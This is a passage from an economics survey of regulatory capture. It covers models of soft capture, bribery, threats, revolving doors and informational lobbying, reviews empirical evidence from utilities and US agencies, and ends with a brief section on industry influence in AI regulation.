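It has three ways to respond. It can do without the regulator, accept the firm's study but give it less weight, or pay the regulator according to whether the report turns out to fit the firm. The last of these can be very expensive. Let μ_R and μ_F be the probabilities that the regulator's study and the firm's study identify the firm's type correctly. The bonus for a correct report must be at least

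m/(μ_R − μ_F),

because doing the research raises the chance of earning it only by the difference. If the two studies are right 90% and 70% of the time, the bonus has to be five times the cost of the research. It must be higher still if the firm can offer bribes, since a regulator that intends to do its own study once again has something to sell.

Agrell and Gautier conclude that the government should tolerate soft capture when the firm's study is reasonably accurate and not much worse than the regulator's. Expertise at the agency remains valuable even if the agency never uses it, because the firm has to supply a better study to keep a more expert regulator from producing its own.

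Their main example is the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration. Between 1971 and 2004, the workforce it covered doubled to 115 million, while its staff fell from 2,300 to 2,100. It adopted many standards written by trade and professional associations. When it regulated vinyl chloride, a chemical used to make plastic, it relied on an estimate by industry consultants that compliance would cost $1 billion. The actual cost was between $228 million and $278 million. Soft capture would produce such a gap, but firms may also have found cheaper methods once they had to comply.

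In Sweden, the electricity industry influenced the form of a rule on compensating customers after power cuts. In 2001 the energy regulator endorsed a voluntary compensation scheme designed by the electricity companies' association. When parliament later pressed for independent rules, the regulator's 2005 proposal drew on that scheme's structure and amounts. This shows where the rule came from, but not that an independent study would have led to a better one.

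### The safeguards compared

Estache and Wren-Lewis warn that a measure against illegal influence may push firms towards legal influence instead. Each safeguard also depends on a particular account of how capture works.

| Safeguard | What it depends on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reward damaging evidence and reduce the firm's stake | The agency can prove what it reports, and Congress is benevolent | Taxes and weaker incentives to cut costs |
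| Forbid payments to the firm | False costs raise prices, and consumers can expose them cheaply | Customers buy too little, and searches cost money |
| Subsidise consumer groups | The groups find new evidence and are not captured themselves | Taxes |
| Split monitoring among regulators | Regulators do not collude with each other and ask only for safe bribes | Extra staff and poorer coordination |
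| Let the supervisor write the firm's contract | The firm keeps some secrets from the supervisor, and side contracts hold | Extra pay for bearing risk |
| Shorten terms of office | Side contracts rest on repeated dealings | Less experience and more worry about the next job |
| Pay the regulator for accurate reports | Later events show whether a report was right | Large bonuses and a new reason to offer bribes |
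| Keep research expertise at the agency | The firm believes the agency could do its own study | Paying for capacity that may go unused |

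## What did Dal Bó's 2006 review add, and how well does the evidence fit?

Most of the models described so far treat capture as a trade in which an agency hides or distorts information in return for a favour. In *Regulatory Capture*, Dal Bó (2006) discussed this trade alongside other forms of influence. He began with Stigler and Peltzman, then used a three-level agency model in the spirit of Laffont and Tirole to examine influence and discretion inside government. To get richer predictions, he turned to models of several groups competing for one official, revolving doors between agencies and industry, lobbying with information, coercion, and influence over committees. He also reviewed evidence on regulatory outcomes, revolving doors and how governments select regulators, with an emphasis on utilities.

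Dal Bó called the evidence on the causes and consequences of capture "scarce". Moss and Carpenter later wrote in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* that this was still broadly correct, though less so than before.

### Several groups bidding for one official

In models of common agency, several interest groups are principals of the same official. Each group announces what it will pay for each possible decision, and the official chooses the decision with the greatest personal benefit, including the payments. *Plata o Plomo?* (Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella, 2006) compares the official in these models to an auctioneer.

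Suppose an official can set a high or a low price and does not care which. A producer gains $5 million from the high price, and the factories that buy its product gain $3 million from the low one. The factories will bid up to $3 million, so the producer matches that sum and gets the high price. If the factories never organise, the producer gets the high price for almost nothing. So a small payment may mean that nobody bid against the producer, not that the producer had little influence.

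In the common agency model, buyers have power as soon as they can pay, whereas in the 1991 model they have none. But the common agency model assumes, as Stigler did, that the official is free to choose.

Many agencies have several commissioners, and corrupting all of them can cost far less than corrupting one, a problem Dal Bó took up in a separate paper on committees. Suppose a group promises each of five commissioners $1 million for a favourable vote if it is decisive and $100 if it is not. If the commissioners care only about the final decision and the money, and would each accept the group's preferred outcome for $1 million, each does better by voting for the group whatever the others do. All five then vote for it, so no single vote is decisive and the group pays $500. The scheme works only if the group can observe the votes and the commissioners believe its promise.

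### Influence through information

A group can also influence an official by supplying facts. The official knows the group has an interest in the decision and discounts what it says, so models of informational lobbying are about when the official should believe the group.

Lobbying can be convincing because it is expensive. Suppose a regulator wants to allow a price rise only if a firm's costs are high. The rise is worth $5 million to a high-cost firm, which would otherwise run at a loss, and $2 million to a low-cost firm. If making the case requires a $3 million campaign, only the high-cost firm will pay for one, so the regulator can infer from the spending that the firm's costs are high. The firm spends heavily and gets what it wants, but the regulator has still made the right decision.

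In Nolan McCarty's model of complex regulation, which Moss and Carpenter discuss, even a regulator who wants only the public good may have to rely on the industry for expertise in a field like finance. Policy then tends to favour the industry, though, as with soft capture, there is no bargain that could be exposed. The resulting policy may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

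Moss and Carpenter point out that a casual observer could easily confuse this situation with the kind of collusion Laffont and Tirole described. The remedies differ, however. Splitting the work between regulators can make collusion harder, but it can also leave each regulator with less expertise and make both more dependent on the industry.

### Threats alongside bribes

The agency models let a group reward an official but not punish one. In *Capture by Threat* (2003), Dal Bó and Di Tella made the opposite assumption. In their model, an honest policymaker who wants re-election would always choose good policies, but a group that can harass the policymaker sometimes prevents this. The public may then want to ignore damaging stories about policymakers' private lives and to make office more rewarding, so that policymakers have more reason to resist.

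Dal Bó and colleagues combined threats with bribes. Their title, "silver or lead?", is the choice that Colombian drug cartels gave judges, though the model also covers lawsuits and smear campaigns. An official earns a wage *w* and bears a cost *c*, such as guilt or the risk of exposure, for doing the group a favour. The group offers a bribe *b* and threatens a punishment *p*. The official gives in if

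w + b − c ≥ w − p, that is, if b ≥ c − p.

If *c* is $100,000 and carrying out the threat would hurt the official as much as losing $60,000, a bribe of $40,000 is enough. The official ends up $60,000 worse off than without the group, whether they accept or refuse. Low bribes can therefore be a sign of strong threats.

Threats also affect who applies for the job. Suppose the post pays $150,000. Without threats, it attracts people who could earn up to $150,000 elsewhere, but with the threat above, it attracts only those who could earn up to $90,000. If groups can use only bribes, making bribery easier increases corruption but does not lower the quality of officials. When groups can also use threats, easier bribery can lower quality, because groups that had stayed out now find it worthwhile to exert pressure, and they use threats as well as bribes.

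In the 1991 model, Congress guards against capture by outbidding the firm for the agency's evidence. If the firm can also punish an agency that reports, the reward has to cover the punishment as well as the bribe. Legal immunity for officials might reduce this threat. Dal Bó and colleagues found that immunity makes corruption less frequent where weak courts make it easy for groups to bring false accusations, although it also shields corrupt officials. In 2002 the president of Argentina's central bank asked for such immunity, partly because the bank was struggling to recruit directors, and resigned when the Argentine Congress refused.

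Their evidence that threats work consists of individual cases. In June 2002, for example, the Colombian guerrilla group FARC demanded that 463 mayors resign. Within two months it had killed two of them and 222 had resigned. Such cases show that coercion can influence officials, but not how often regulated firms use it.

### A job offer that everyone can see

An agency official may hope to work for the industry later, and a firm can use that hope by promising a job in return for silence. No court would enforce such a promise, so De Chiara and Schwarz asked when officials would believe it.

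In their model, one firm faces a long series of experts, each of whom works for the agency for one period. In each period, the firm wants permission to sell a new product, which may be unsafe. If it is unsafe, the expert finds hard (verifiable) evidence of this and can sometimes hide it, at a personal cost.

With a secret bribe, whichever side acts second can cheat, and later experts never learn whether the firm paid. But they can see whether lenient predecessors got good jobs, and if the firm breaks its promise of a job once, they stop hiding evidence.

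The most that the firm can credibly offer, on top of what the expert would earn elsewhere, is

δq(1 − η)G / (1 − δqη).

Here *G* is the firm's gain from selling the product, *q* is the probability that the product is unsafe, and η is the probability that the expert cannot hide the evidence. The discount factor δ is what a dollar next period is worth to the firm today. A more patient firm can promise more because it cares more about the leniency it would lose by breaking its promise.

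De Chiara and Schwarz illustrate their results with G = 20, q = 0.5, η = 0.8 and a cost of hiding evidence of 0.5. If the money amounts are in millions of dollars and δ is 0.9, the firm can promise a premium of up to $2.81 million, far more than the $0.5 million it costs the expert to hide the evidence. At δ = 0.2 it can promise only $0.43 million, so the expert reports honestly. Rare dealings mean a lower δ, so they reduce the threat of capture here, as in Martimort's model.

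The government can respond in three ways:

- **A bonus for unfavourable evidence.** At δ = 0.9 it must be $2.31 million, which is the premium minus the cost of hiding evidence. The government pays it half the time, so with a shadow cost of public funds of 0.3 the loss to society averages $0.35 million per period.
- **A blanket ban on joining the industry.** This removes the firm's reward, but the industry loses the expertise of every departing official.
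- **A conditional ban.** Only experts who reported unfavourable evidence may join the industry. The firm can no longer reward leniency, and the industry loses expertise only after favourable reports.

The conditional ban is always better than the blanket ban in this model. It is also better than the bonus if an expert adds less than about $0.69 million to the firm's profits. If experts must work to find evidence, the conditional ban also gives them a reason to look.

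A ban on firms hiring experts who reported in their favor works only where a report clearly helps or hurts the firm, as when a patent examiner grants or refuses a patent. The ban could backfire if experts could fabricate damaging evidence to qualify for a job. A firm might also neglect safety so that it could hire the expert who reported the problem. The United States already has a similar rule for procurement officials, who may not take pay from a contractor for a time after awarding it a contract above a certain value.

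### Do regulators act with the next job in mind?

The prospect of a private-sector job could also make regulators stricter. Employers may want people who know the rules well, and an official can show this knowledge by enforcing them. Economists call this the schooling hypothesis.

Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found a way to observe officials' interest in outside jobs before they leave. For one year after leaving, senior US federal employees may not contact their former agency on official matters or advise foreign entities. The restriction applies only to those whose base pay reaches a set threshold, so an official can avoid it by earning slightly less.

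Using payroll records of 22 million employees from 2004 to 2021, they found 35 agencies where an unusual number of staff earned just below the threshold. They estimate that 31% of staff in these agencies respond to the incentive and give up about $11,000 in pay. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, was exempt until 2013, and the cluster appears there only after the exemption ended. This timing makes it hard to attribute the pattern to federal pay scales.

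The pay data test one part of the agency mechanism, that officials value what firms can offer. They do not show that officials hide evidence in return. Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that agencies with such clusters impose 51% fewer paperwork regulations than others, which fits capture better than schooling. But they caution that the clusters do not occur at random. Something else about these agencies could explain both the clusters and the smaller number of regulations.

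A study of patent examiners by Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), which De Chiara and Schwarz summarise, comes closer to the hidden decision. Examiners granted more patents to law firms that later hired them, and those patents received fewer citations. The difference in grants shrank when firms were less likely to hire, as in recessions. Favouritism would explain all three findings. If the examiners had gone to work for firms with better inventions, the citations should not have been lower. Even so, the data cannot show what an examiner knew about an application when granting it.

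Other results point the other way. De Chiara and Schwarz report that SEC lawyers who later joined law firms had tended, if anything, to enforce the rules more aggressively, although those who went to work in Washington were laxer. At Moody's, a credit rating firm, more accurate analysts were more likely to move to the banks whose securities they rated. In a 2025 CLS Blue Sky Blog post, *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context*, researchers who conducted a newer empirical study argue that restrictions should depend on the agency an official leaves and the job they take.

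### Prices, profits and power cuts

Research on utilities mostly compares outcomes under different institutions. Some American states elect their utility regulators, while in others politicians appoint them. Besley and Coate (2003), in *Elected Versus Appointed Regulators*, argue that this matters because voters have only one vote for governor, and few base it on electricity prices. A governor can therefore appoint regulators who please the industry without losing much support. In an election for the regulator alone, prices are the main issue, so candidates have reason to side with consumers.

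*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley, 2002) tests this by comparing electricity prices in 40 states that kept the same method of choosing regulators from 1960 to 1997. It reports that households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less, at 1992 prices. Regulators there also passed on less of any change in costs. But these states had more power interruptions between 1984 and 1997, possibly because low prices discouraged investment.

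Following the same states over decades makes it less likely that the result reflects one unusual year, but the states chose their own methods of selecting regulators, perhaps for reasons that also affect prices. Besley considers this problem poorly understood. The study tests a theory about voters, and an appointed regulator could set higher prices without hiding anything.

Campaign money is another possible channel of capture. After the repeal of a federal law on utility holding companies, 30 states allowed electric utilities to make political donations and 20 did not. In *Power Play*, Van Orden compared the two groups and found strong evidence that looser limits can lead to capture of state utility commissions. This fits Laffont and Tirole's suggestion that a firm might help an agency's political patrons instead of its staff. It would also fit common agency, in which politicians sell favourable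 prices openly and no information is hidden.

Outside the United States, Dal Bó and Rossi (2007) studied 80 electricity distributors in 13 Latin American countries. Firms in more corrupt countries used more labour and other inputs to deliver the same output. In Dal Bó and Rossi's model, managers in such countries put less effort into running the firm well and more into seeking favours. The 1991 model also predicts low effort under the threat of capture, but there it results from a contract that Congress weakens on purpose. Data on inputs and outputs cannot distinguish the two explanations.

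Berha and Khemani (2026), in *Unreliable Electricity in Developing Countries*, ran a broader test with 190 utilities in 93 countries from 2012 to 2023. Customers had longer and more frequent power cuts where experts rated the control of corruption as weak, even after adjusting for national income. The relationship was no longer statistically significant in comparisons within countries. Comparing each utility only with itself over time gave weak evidence that power cuts lasted longer as control of corruption worsened.

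These weaker results may reflect limits in the data. The corruption scale runs from 0 to 6, but about 65% of countries fall between 1.5 and 2.5, and ratings change little from year to year. Utilities also report their own power cuts, and utilities in corrupt countries may underreport them, which would hide part of the relationship. In any case, the ratings describe whole countries, so the corruption could involve customers who steal electricity or politicians who direct supply to their supporters, with no regulator taking part.

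### Have claims of capture outrun the evidence?

Because every regulatory decision benefits someone, it is easy to infer that whoever benefited captured the regulator, and Moss and Carpenter argue that scholars have often done so with little evidence. In 1927, for example, the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the range of frequencies open to broadcasters. Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the record and found no sign of improper pressure from existing stations, although later writers had treated the decision as a classic case of those stations keeping out competitors. Every major interest group, including listeners and radio manufacturers, had supported the decision.

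Moss and Carpenter also object to treating capture as all or nothing. They call capture weak if the regulation still does more good than harm, and strong if it does not. Suppose a safety rule has benefits of $100 million and costs of $60 million. If industry influence reduces the benefits by $30 million, the public still gains $10 million, and abolishing the rule would be a mistake. If it reduces them by $50 million, the public would be better off without the rule. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is rare, and they credit existing safeguards such as courts, the press and public consultation for this.

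Their demand for evidence of how influence worked is reasonable, but a collusion-proof scheme leaves no bribes for a historian to find. A direct test would need to compare the contracts of similar firms whose regulators differ in how easily they could hide evidence.

### Capture in AI regulation

Writers on AI regulation have mostly used the idea of capture to classify forms of industry influence. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who most often mentioned companies' power to set the agenda. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The most common categories were influence over public debate and expert knowledge, and the evasion or contested interpretation of laws. These counts don't measure how much the mechanisms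 change regulation, and they are likely to miss the case at the centre of the agency models, in which a regulator learns something damaging about a company and nobody else finds out.
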